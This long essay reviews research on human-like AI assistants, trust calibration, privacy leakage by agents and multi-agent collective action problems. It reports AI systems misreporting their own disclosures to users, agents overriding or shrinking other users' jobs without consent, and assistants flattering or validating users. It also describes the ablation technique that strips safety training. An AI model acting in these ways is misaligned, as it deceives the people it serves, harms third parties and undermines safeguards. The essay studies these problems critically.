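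To test whether the counts matched people's impressions, the team had 1,101 adults talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. Some used a version instructed to show many of the behaviours, and the rest used one instructed to show few. The first group rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4 out of 5, and the second at 3.25. Participants also wrote a short paragraph describing the chatbot, and a program estimated whether human or non-human pronouns fit the description better. At the median, human pronouns were four times as likely to fit as non-human ones in the first group, and three times as likely in the second.

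So the behaviours affect how human a chatbot seems. But the two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which matter most. It also measured perceptions rather than harm. Even the restrained version scored above the middle of the scale, which suggests that fluent conversation is enough to make a chatbot seem fairly human.

The method is also limited to English text, one main style of simulated user and conversations of five turns, while people may use an assistant for years. Its opening messages were designed to draw out human-like replies, so the rates do not show how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

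The results expose a gap in the minimum rules. Ibrahim and colleagues think the four models resemble each other because developers train away references to a family or a childhood while encouraging friendliness. The rules forbid invented childhoods, which developers were already suppressing, but barely address validation, which appeared throughout the results and can reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions. A reviewer who checks only the three rules could approve an assistant that agrees with everything its user believes.

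### The case for letting users choose

Other critics would say the rules are too strict. A novelist may want to interview a character, someone dreading a conversation with their father may want to rehearse it with a convincing stand-in, and lonely adults may enjoy a companion that talks about its day. None of them is deceived, because they asked for the fiction and know it is fiction. Gabriel and colleagues also leave users room to decide what kind of relationship they want with an assistant.

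The exception in the third rule covers the novelist and the rehearsal well enough. It is harder to apply to the companion, because the report does not say who decides whether wanting company is a "justifiable goal". If the developer decides, it may overrule an adult about a private matter, but if the user's wish is enough, the exception covers every companion app, including those that profit from users' attachment.

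Users who consent to a humanlike persona aren't deceived by it, but they may still become attached to it. Nass's participants knew they were using computers and were polite to them anyway, and a person can come to depend on a companion without believing that it is conscious. This is a reason to judge companions partly by their effects over months, and to use a persona only in conversations where the user has asked for it. If a novelist has an assistant play a sailor, for example, it should drop the character when she asks about her tax return. The risk of attachment is also a reason to avoid sudden changes like the one that upset Replika users. Akbulut and colleagues recommend explaining such changes and involving users in them.

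### Side effects of denying a mind

A second objection is that training a model to follow the rules may change its other answers. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models: Llama-3-8B-IT from Meta, and Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT from Google. The study comes from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and two of its authors, Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, also worked on the 2024 report.

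The researchers did not train one model to deny consciousness and compare it with another that had no such training. They took finished models, which had already gone through safety training, and altered their internal activity while they answered questions. At each step of its calculations, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. Earlier research had found that one direction in this space, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, largely governs whether a model refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues removed it:

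$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

This undoes much of the effect of safety training, so the model will also help with harmful requests. In a separate condition they left the refusal direction alone and added a "consciousness vector", $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, with strength $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

They found $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ by comparing a model's average activity on replies that affirm consciousness with its activity on replies that deny it. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds, and compared the ratings with those of 500 people in the United States.

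| How much mind the model attributes to | Unaltered model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

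Both changes also made the models express more belief in God and the supernatural. On 95 questions from the long-running US General Social Survey, both moved the models' answers closer to the American public's. For instance, when asked whether there is life after death, the unaltered models leaned towards no (−0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1), while those with the consciousness vector leaned towards yes (0.53), as the public does (0.61). The models' ability to work out what other people believe or intend did not change significantly.

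Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training entangles a model's denials about itself with its views of other minds. Their table supports a narrower concern than their title suggests. On chatbots, technology and nature, the unaltered models were already very close to people's views, and both changes pushed the models well past those views. The unaltered models fell clearly short only on animals, by 2.2 points. That shortfall could matter to someone who asks an assistant whether hens suffer in cages.

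Safety training teaches a model many things besides denying consciousness, and Kim and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the denial causes the shortfall. The consciousness vector might also carry a general tendency to say yes, since the researchers built it from replies that affirm consciousness and replies that deny it. Scores for humans stayed steady, which counts against that explanation, but the survey answers became more positive throughout. The largest of the three models has only 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so today's leading assistants may behave differently. Side effects can also disappear. When the study began, suppressing claims of consciousness harmed the models' reasoning about other people's minds, but the problem faded with newer releases.

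None of this is a good reason to let assistants claim feelings. Kim and colleagues accept that such claims can feed delusions, and the altered models greatly overrated the minds of chatbots, which is the mistake the rules are meant to prevent. The findings matter more for how a developer carries out the second rule. Gabriel and colleagues ask that an assistant not claim to have thoughts and feelings, which is different from training it to insist that it has none. An assistant could say that it is an AI, that whether such systems could have experiences is disputed, and that users should not rely on it to care about them. Whatever wording developers choose, they can ask the model about hens, dogs and religious belief before and after the training, and correct the training if those answers have changed too.

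## When trust in an assistant is warranted

People trust an assistant more readily when it seems human, whether or not it deserves their trust. The 2024 report uses a definition from management research, in which trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to what they do because you expect them to do something that matters to you, even though you may be unable to monitor or control them. Trust is also specific to a task, so someone might trust an assistant to find a train but not to choose a pension.

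According to the report's chapter on trust, users' trust should be well calibrated, meaning that they rely on an assistant more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. If an assistant is right about trains 99% of the time and about pensions 70% of the time, a user should check its pension advice far more often. Too little trust is also a mistake, because people then miss out on useful help. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) develops the chapter's argument and adds that distrust may be concentrated among older people and communities that technology has disadvantaged before.

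### Two kinds of trust, two parties to trust

Competence trust is the belief that an assistant or its developer can do the job. Alignment trust is the belief that it will act in the user's interests. For example, a self-employed plumber who asks an assistant to prepare his tax return could misplace his trust in four ways.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It invents a tax rule, and he doesn't know enough to question it | It has learned that users like large refunds, so it claims his family holiday as a business expense |
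| The developer | The company has never consulted a tax adviser and has no idea how often the assistant is wrong | A lender pays the company a fee, and the assistant recommends that lender when he can't pay his bill |

Each of these failures takes different evidence to detect. Testing the assistant on sample tax returns could reveal the invented rule but not the lender's fee. Researchers can also measure the two kinds of trust separately. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes some questions about whether an assistant "has my best interests in mind" and others about whether it has the necessary expertise.

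The 2024 chapter defines competence trust only for the assistant. Manzini and colleagues extend it to the developer, and say that earlier work on trust in AI often neglected over-trust in the developer's competence. This over-trust matters most for products that meet basic needs, such as helping a disabled person live independently, because a well-meaning company may know little about those needs.

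The line between competence and alignment isn't always clear. One of the chapter's examples of misplaced alignment trust is a medical assistant trained on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. It gives convincing but unsafe advice, which could just as well be a failure of competence.

Manzini and colleagues consider trust in an assistant justified if the assistant has the capabilities it is supposed to have and is aligned with the user's values and interests. This requires a developer with the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to align it. Users can't see most of this, so in practice Manzini and colleagues ask whether users have good reasons to believe it. A user can have good reasons and still be wrong, like someone who hires an electrician with a forged certificate.

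### The objection that only people can be trusted

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting AI. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, call the usual account of trust in AI "fundamentally misplaced". The standard argument separates trust from reliance. I rely on an alarm clock because it has rung every morning, and if it fails I feel annoyed but not betrayed. When I trust a friend, I also believe something about her goodwill or her commitments to me. On this view, an assistant has neither, so only people and institutions can be trusted or betray trust. Critics add that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes software sound human and draws attention away from the company that sells it.

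Manzini and colleagues have three replies. People can trust an assistant indirectly, by trusting those who built or tested it. Many users also feel that they trust the assistant itself, even when they know it is a machine, and this leaves them open to harm. Finally, mere reliance requires predictable behaviour, which complex AI systems often lack, so dealing with them involves uncertainty, as trusting a person does.

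The third reply is the weakest, because the weather is uncertain too and people don't trust it the way they trust a friend. The paper concedes that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone. The first two replies are enough to justify studying the subject, but they don't answer the critics' good point about the grid. "Alignment trust" in an assistant is a prediction about how it will behave, while in a developer it is trust in the full sense, because a company can make commitments and break them.

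### How well people calibrate

How much people rely on an assistant does not closely match how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that in the opening conversations one version was always right, one was always wrong, and one was right half the time.

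When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unhelpful one 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, rather than gradually coming to trust a good one, and cut back only when they saw it fail. In a separate experiment with feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

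Students in a pilot study got 47% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing, so participants had little chance of spotting a bad argument on their own. But people often consult an assistant because a question is too hard for them to judge themselves. A plumber who uses one for his tax return may not find out for a year that the return was wrong, and if it was right, he may never get confirmation.

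People also become less willing to admit they don't know something when they can consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model almost always got these wrong. In the first two experiments, participants without AI said "I don't know" to 36% and 44% of the questions. Among those who could consult the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%.

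In the third experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The researchers then offered other participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. Those with AI consulted it a little less and got 17% right, about half the 33% that participants without AI got under the same incentives. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines, and participants again almost never answered "I don't know".

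Participants kept deferring to the assistant, with great confidence, on questions where it lacked its usual reliability. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong, and several stronger models often answered all but the hardest correctly. The figures therefore don't measure how much harm assistants do on ordinary questions, where following them is usually sensible.

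*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. A test of calibration needs both measures, because someone who accepts every AI answer scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

Changing an assistant's interface may lead people to follow more of its correct advice but override less of its incorrect advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The second group trusted the advice more but was no better at telling good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, about two thirds of overrides rejected correct advice. People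 who followed every recommendation would have done better than either group, which casts doubt on relying on human checking to catch an assistant's mistakes.

### Where justified trust could come from

If users can't learn from experience how much to trust an assistant, they need other evidence. Manzini and colleagues, as in the 2024 chapter, look for it in the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside governance.

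At the design level, developers can measure how often the tax assistant is wrong, study whether a label such as "expert" makes people trust it too much, and keep monitoring it after release. This work gives the best evidence of the assistant's competence, and it can reveal some misaligned behaviour, such as the inflated refund claim. But developers can't test every situation in advance, and models sometimes behave in surprising ways only when given a new kind of input. Design tests also can't show that the company will keep the plumber's bank records to itself.

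Whether trust in an assistant is warranted depends on how the company behind it behaves. The company can publish its principles, set up review bodies, give its testers independence from the product team, and report problems after release. Most usefully, it can make claims precise enough for someone to prove false. An outsider can check the claim that an assistant prepared 970 of 1,000 sample tax returns correctly, but not a general claim that it is safe. Even if nobody disproves a precise claim, it may still be false. Companies may have good reasons to keep some information secret, and they have commercial reasons to present the rest favourably. A company also improves its reputation as soon as it signs a set of commitments, and often suffers little if it breaks them. The 2024 chapter cites the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking, and Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

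Regulators, auditors and professional bodies can check the company's claims, punish it and give users a way to seek redress. This is the only one of the three levels that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. But one company may build the underlying model and another the tax assistant. The model's developer can't foresee every use, and the assistant's developer may have no access to the model's inner workings, so each can blame the other for an error.

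Manzini and colleagues say that all this evidence can only signal trustworthiness, since some uncertainty always remains. But the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. A hospital patient may know nothing about her surgeon's motives and still feel confident, because licences and laws govern what surgeons do. The paper suggests that a relationship should rest on assurances of this kind when the two sides may have competing interests. Most users and developers are in this position, including Google, which employs all six authors. By the paper's reasoning, Google's users should look for such assurances before they rely on its good intentions.

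Guarantees help only if users understand them, but companies often write their documentation for regulators and experts. Given the experiments on feedback, showing users the assistant's error rate for a type of task when they request it would probably help more.

### Privacy as a test of alignment trust

An assistant that writes emails and makes payments needs access to a great deal of personal information, and its user won't read everything it sends. The report's privacy chapter bases its standard on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the early 2000s. Nissenbaum holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from, whereas an older view compares privacy to closed curtains and divides information into public and private. Under her theory, a medical team can appropriately see a patient's history even if she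 has never met them, but her colleagues can't.

Whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. An assistant overshares if, while arranging dinner with a friend's assistant, it explains that the restaurant must be near the clinic where the user's partner is being treated for a sexually transmitted infection. It can also share too little, such as by failing to give the ambulance service the user's location and medical history when the user collapses.

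Consenting to share information with an assistant doesn't make every later use of it appropriate. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes someone who tells an assistant about a medical condition to get health advice, and may even have switched on its memory. If the assistant later uses the condition in an email to a colleague, it breaks the norms under which the person shared that information.

The chapter also raises two concerns about the personal information developers collect. A company might reuse it for its own purposes, or an outsider might extract it from a model trained on it. Differential privacy addresses the second concern by adding random noise during training, so that the model behaves almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. More noise gives better protection but makes it harder for the model to learn.

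### Filling in a form

At Google, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, turned the theory into a working design. Their assistant had a file of up to 51 facts about an invented person and filled in forms such as a job application or a newsletter subscription. Eight people judged which facts each kind of form needed, and existing law took precedence where it applied. The team then scored the assistant on two measures:

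$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{fields filled that should be blank}}{\text{fields that should be blank}}\qquad \text{utility}=\frac{\text{fields filled correctly}}{\text{fields that should be filled}}$$

The simplest version filled in the form itself and had instructions to leave out anything inappropriate. The others added a supervisor, a separate call to the model that decided whether the assistant should fill in each field. In the most elaborate version, the supervisor first wrote an "information flow card" listing the sender, the recipient and the other features that matter in Nissenbaum's theory.

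| Version | Leakage, Gemini Ultra | Utility, Gemini Ultra | Leakage, Gemini Pro | Utility, Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 21% | 79% | 46% | 71% |
| Supervisor answers yes or no | 3% | 82% | 1% | 66% |
| Supervisor uses a flow card | 1% | 86% | 4% | 72% |

Most of the reduction in leakage came from having the assistant decide whether to share information in a separate step. The flow card mainly helped the assistant fill in more of the fields it should, and with the smaller Gemini Pro, the assistant leaked slightly more when it used the card than when it made a plain yes-or-no decision. The experiment was also an easy case, with neatly labelled facts, fictional Americans and no one trying to trick the assistant. Even so, about a quarter of the cases remained unsettled after considering the raters' judgments and the law. Norms will be harder to establish where people's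 experiences differ more. For example, sharing a name and address with the emergency services seems harmless to many people, but not to some who have reason to fear the police.

### Assistants with the run of the inbox

Free writing is much harder for assistants than filling in forms. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would not, and ChatGPT in 57%. In 2026 researchers began to test agents that read across several apps and then send something. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list when personal items were next to it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 workplace and personal apps.

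| Test | Agent | Did the task | Leaked something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych | Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% |

Both teams chose tasks that had already made other agents leak, so the figures are useful for comparing agents but not for estimating how often leaks happen in daily life. They also come from general agent software, not the Gemini app, and neither test included a Gemini 4 model. Still, Google's models were among those that leaked most in both tests, two years after Google researchers had shown how to reduce leaks in a simpler setting.

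Competence doesn't guarantee alignment here. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 15 agents at including the information a task required, but the worst at leaving out the rest. *CI-Work* (2026) found that workplace agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. A satisfied user may therefore not realize that the assistant shared too much.

Agents are better at protecting information that looks secret than information that is private only in certain contexts. In tests by Guo and colleagues, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. A single run without a leak is also weak evidence that an agent will protect private information, since repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

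Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks with a fairly simple instruction, telling three agents to name the recipient and the norms appropriate to that recipient before writing anything. The instruction is similar to the flow card of 2024. Among the tasks the agents attempted, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents also included the necessary information more often. A separate program that censored each finished message also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that the share of successful tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

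Asking the agent afterwards what it shared is less dependable. *Trilemma* (2026) examined the written reasoning behind 38 cases in which open-weight models disclosed something confidential. The models had usually identified the risk and then justified the disclosure anyway. In about five cases, the agent's report to the user understated what it had disclosed. A user who wants to know what an assistant shared needs a record of the messages it sent.

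People seem to value such safeguards more than a good reputation. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various uses of personal information were appropriate. Protections such as anonymisation affected their answers more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

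## Assessing effects on society

An assistant that keeps its user's secrets and gives honest advice can still make life harder for people it never deals with. The section on society in the 2024 report covers such effects. Cooperation is probably its least familiar subject, because harm can arise even when every assistant does exactly what its user wants.

### Holding more tables than you need

Suppose Ana and Ben, who don't know each other, both want to eat out on Friday but haven't decided where. Each has an assistant that can book one table, or book several at different restaurants and cancel the extras on the day. Booking several keeps the user's options open but leaves fewer tables for everyone else. The invented scores below show how good an evening each can expect, with Ana's score first.

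| | Ben's assistant holds one | Ben's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant holds one | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana's assistant holds several | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ana's assistant does better for her by holding several tables, whatever Ben's assistant does. If Ben's holds one, she gets 4 instead of 3, and if Ben's holds several, she gets 2 instead of 1. Ben's assistant faces the same choice. So if each assistant does its best for its user, both will hold several tables, and Ana and Ben will get 2 each when they could have had 3. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. It resembles the failure of favouring a user over society, except that here the users lose too.

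A company's own tests can easily miss the problem. If it gives the new feature to 1% of its users, nearly everyone still holds one table, so the test group scores 4 and the feature looks like an improvement. Once all users have it, each scores 2. If the company then tests a return to single tables on a small group, that group scores 1, so going back looks like a mistake.

There are several ways out. Restaurants could charge for unused tables, and if the charge costs a user more than one point, holding a single table becomes the best choice whatever the other assistant does. Repeated dealings can also help. Let $\delta$ be the chance, after each Friday, that the same two assistants will compete again. If both always hold one table, each user can expect a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. If Ana's assistant grabs several tables once and Ben's retaliates from then on, she gets 4 the first time and 2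 every time after that, so restraint pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta\ge\tfrac12.$$

Neighbours and coworkers often meet that condition, but strangers whose assistants compete once a year do not. Gabriel and colleagues worry about this difference because reputation and social norms usually hold self-interest in check, and assistants could give many people a powerful way to pursue it without those limits. People already do something similar with software that buys up tickets for resale.

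If Ana and Ben use the same company's assistant, the company can set one rule for both and so choose between 3 each and 2 each. A rival could still attract customers with an assistant that holds several tables. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want a regulator to impose such limits, or the industry to agree on them, with penalties large enough that no company gains by breaking them for its users.

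Rules of this kind suit clear cases but are less useful for questions like whether to buy a ticket to the neighbourhood fireworks when you can see them from the street. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list of such rules in advance. They would like assistants to learn social norms and follow them as they change, but how to do this is still a research problem.

### Commitment and runaway feedback

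Assistants can also interfere with each other when their users want to meet. In the report's example, Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and the town may have only one restaurant of each kind. Suppose sushi together is worth 3 to Rita and 2 to Robert, pizza together is worth 2 to Rita and 3 to Robert, and eating apart is worth nothing to either. If Rita's assistant books a non-refundable table for sushi a split second before Robert's acts, his best choice is to join her.

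The assistant that commits to a restaurant first gets its user's way. Developers could then compete to build assistants that commit sooner and more firmly, until both assistants book at once and the friends pay for dinner in two different places. Robert may also come to trust Rita less without either of them realising that the assistants were responsible. These problems hardly matter for one dinner, but Gabriel and colleagues would have serious misgivings if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing a budget between schools and social care.

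Commitment can also solve the problem it creates. Ana's assistant could promise to hold one table if Ben's does the same. Software can make this promise easier to check than a person's, for instance by letting each assistant inspect the rule the other will follow. If neither can back out, both users get 3.

Agents have not been good at keeping ordinary promises to each other. CooperBench tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Breakdowns in commitment accounted for 32% of the failures. Both models date from 2025, and a promise in a chat message is much weaker than one the other agent can verify.

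The report's other main concern is runaway feedback. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and many experts blame automated trading programs whose selling set off more selling. The fall stopped only when a circuit breaker paused trading. Prices then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

Restaurant bookings could escalate in a similar way. Imagine a town with 100 tables where 60 parties go out on a normal Friday. If each assistant holds one table, every party gets one. On a busy Friday, 95 parties go out. They all barely get a table, and the assistants learn to hold two. The following week only 60 parties go out, but their assistants try to hold 120 tables. Fifty parties get two each, ten get none, and 50 tables stay empty. The assistants detect a shortage and learn to book even earlier.

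Before assistants got into the habit of holding more than one table, the town could serve 95 parties, and now it can't serve 60. An assistant that goes back to holding a single table just makes its own user worse off, so the shortage persists until no more than 50 parties want to eat. Gabriel and colleagues warn of tipping points like this one, where a change takes a much larger push to undo than to cause.

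They propose circuit breakers for assistants too. For example, a booking site could release any table that a user hasn't confirmed within an hour. They also want continuous monitoring of assistants' effects, including effects on people who don't use them. They suggest that regulators may need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant, much as aircraft manufacturers must recall a faulty product.

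### One agent each, or one for everyone

In 2024 this was mostly theory. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested it in four simulated settings, where several users with their own goals drew on a resource that could not satisfy them all. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each user had a separate agent that could or could not message the others. The researchers built 77 scenarios, tried up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and by default ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

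The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The separate agents in it could exchange messages.

| What the users shared | What counted as success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all their jobs | Value of the finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines that test code before a release deadline | Value of the code released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
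| A clinic's full calendar | An urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The fourth setting is closest to the report's concerns. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people had personal assistants arrange a shared meal, restaurant reservation or trip, and one member made a special request. A traveller might offer to pay more than an equal share so that others could pay less, or someone might need to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate assistants did.

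These results support the prediction that assistants serving one user each can leave the group worse off. They support the explanation in the restaurant example less strongly, because taking too much was only part of the problem. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding whose work came first.

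Agents running on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looks only at the group's total would reward behaviour that most users would object to.

Much of the trouble among the personal assistants came from timing. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it. But the request reached that agent's working text before it acted in only 47% to 67% of those runs. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of runs, agents also overrode one another, for example by removing a dish that someone had asked for.

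Letting agents message each other did not reliably help. It raised the score in the computing setting, where Opus 5 teams without messages scored only 7%. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them, on the runs completed under both conditions.

More specific fixes worked well:

- In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information that came from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%.
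- In the computing setting, adding a team leader with orders to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.
- For group orders, the researchers took runs that had failed and repeated them with a block on ordering until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs, while a plain repeat rescued 45.5%. Letting only a leader place the order did no better than a plain repeat.

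Separate assistants don't have to do worse if someone sets suitable rules for the space they share. This fits the report's emphasis on institutions, but the right rule differed between settings, and a shared space that develops without planning may have nobody in charge.

A single coordinator would also be hard to introduce outside the laboratory, because it would need everyone's private information and the authority to decide whose needs come first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most current systems implicitly treat one user as the only source of authority.

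*Worse Together* used simulated users and scenarios designed to allow useful compromises, so real disputes may be harder to settle. It did not include a Gemini model, but *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) did. In that study, groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but too many agents chose the same resource. Gemini groups finished 5.04 jobs on average. They finished 5.50 when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number.

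The overall share of agents choosing the popular resource hardly changed, so the different numbers seem to have helped each group split up. Copies of one model that read the same evidence tend to make the same choice, which is harmless when only one copy is choosing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that small quirks in single agents could add up to unwanted results. If most diners in a town used Gemini, their assistants might all pick the same restaurant. Even giving each assistant a random number could then help, though Ana would still have a reason to hold several tables.

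### Later proposals for a world of many agents

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), a comment in *Nature* by Iason Gabriel, Geoff Keeling, Arianna Manzini and James Evans, builds on the report, which several of them helped write. It asks developers and policymakers to look for ways to make systems of many agents work well. Its suggestions include technical standards that let different companies' agents interact, regulatory agents that monitor other agents, shared reports of failures, and safety certificates before release.

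As a starting point, the comment proposes barring an agent from doing anything that would be illegal for its user. Holding five tables is generally legal, so this rule would not help Ana and Ben. The comment also calls for clear responsibility when agents make mistakes, and cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had wrongly offered. Assigning responsibility this way works when one agent harms one customer, but no single assistant causes the shortage when thousands each hold a spare table. Standards and shared reporting look more promising than lawsuits in that case.

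In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what a market among agents should look like. They classify such markets by whether people designed them or they emerged by accident, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They think current trends lead to an accidental and highly permeable market, where something like the 2010 crash could spread to the ordinary economy. A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, but making the market less permeable would require many companies and governments to act together, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is itself a collective action problem.

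In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way and receives payment in the agents' currency, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. In the restaurant case, Ana's assistant could give up a spare table on Friday in return for a better chance at a concert ticket. How fair this is depends on the budgets. If people can buy the currency with ordinary money, richer users will win most of the bidding. Everyone would have the same bargaining power if budgets were equal and nobody could top them up.

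To bid for a user, an assistant also needs information about what the user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for them. After about five minutes of conversation, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented. An assistant with more information could bargain better, but it would also have more private details to keep from the other agents.

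### Unequal access

According to the report's chapter on access, people can lose out by having no assistant, a worse one than other people have, or one that actively harms them. Earlier voice assistants served some people worse than others. Speakers of African American Vernacular English reported changing how they talked to be understood, and some felt alienated. Gabriel and colleagues expect these problems to matter more if hospitals or phone companies start requiring people to deal with them through an assistant. They also see room for optimism, since the same software can in principle serve rich and poor alike, as search engines largely do.

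Research on bargaining since then supports the more pessimistic forecast. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect the gap to grow if assistants negotiate constantly. When Anthropic reran its book market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Better instructions may therefore not make up for a weaker assistant. Companies often reserve their strongest models for paying customers, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. People with cheaper assistants would then get worse deals in every negotiation, and would find this hard to notice because they can't see what deal a stronger assistant would have reached.

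### Misinformation

Gabriel and colleagues predicted that people would believe an assistant's errors because they trust it, and that assistants would tell users what fits their existing views. They also expected low-quality AI text to make reliable information harder to find, and propagandists to use assistants to persuade people one at a time. They noted that researchers disagree about how common online misinformation is and how much it changes political beliefs.

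There is now good evidence that assistants make many errors about the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. One of the report's remedies is to have assistants cite their sources, which helps only if the sources support the answer. The rates may be different now because the models have changed.

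The evidence on persuasion is also worrying. In the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, the methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring messages to individuals added little, so a propagandist may not need the personal targeting that the 2024 chapter warned about. Neither study shows that a whole electorate has become worse informed, which would be much harder to measure.

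### Jobs

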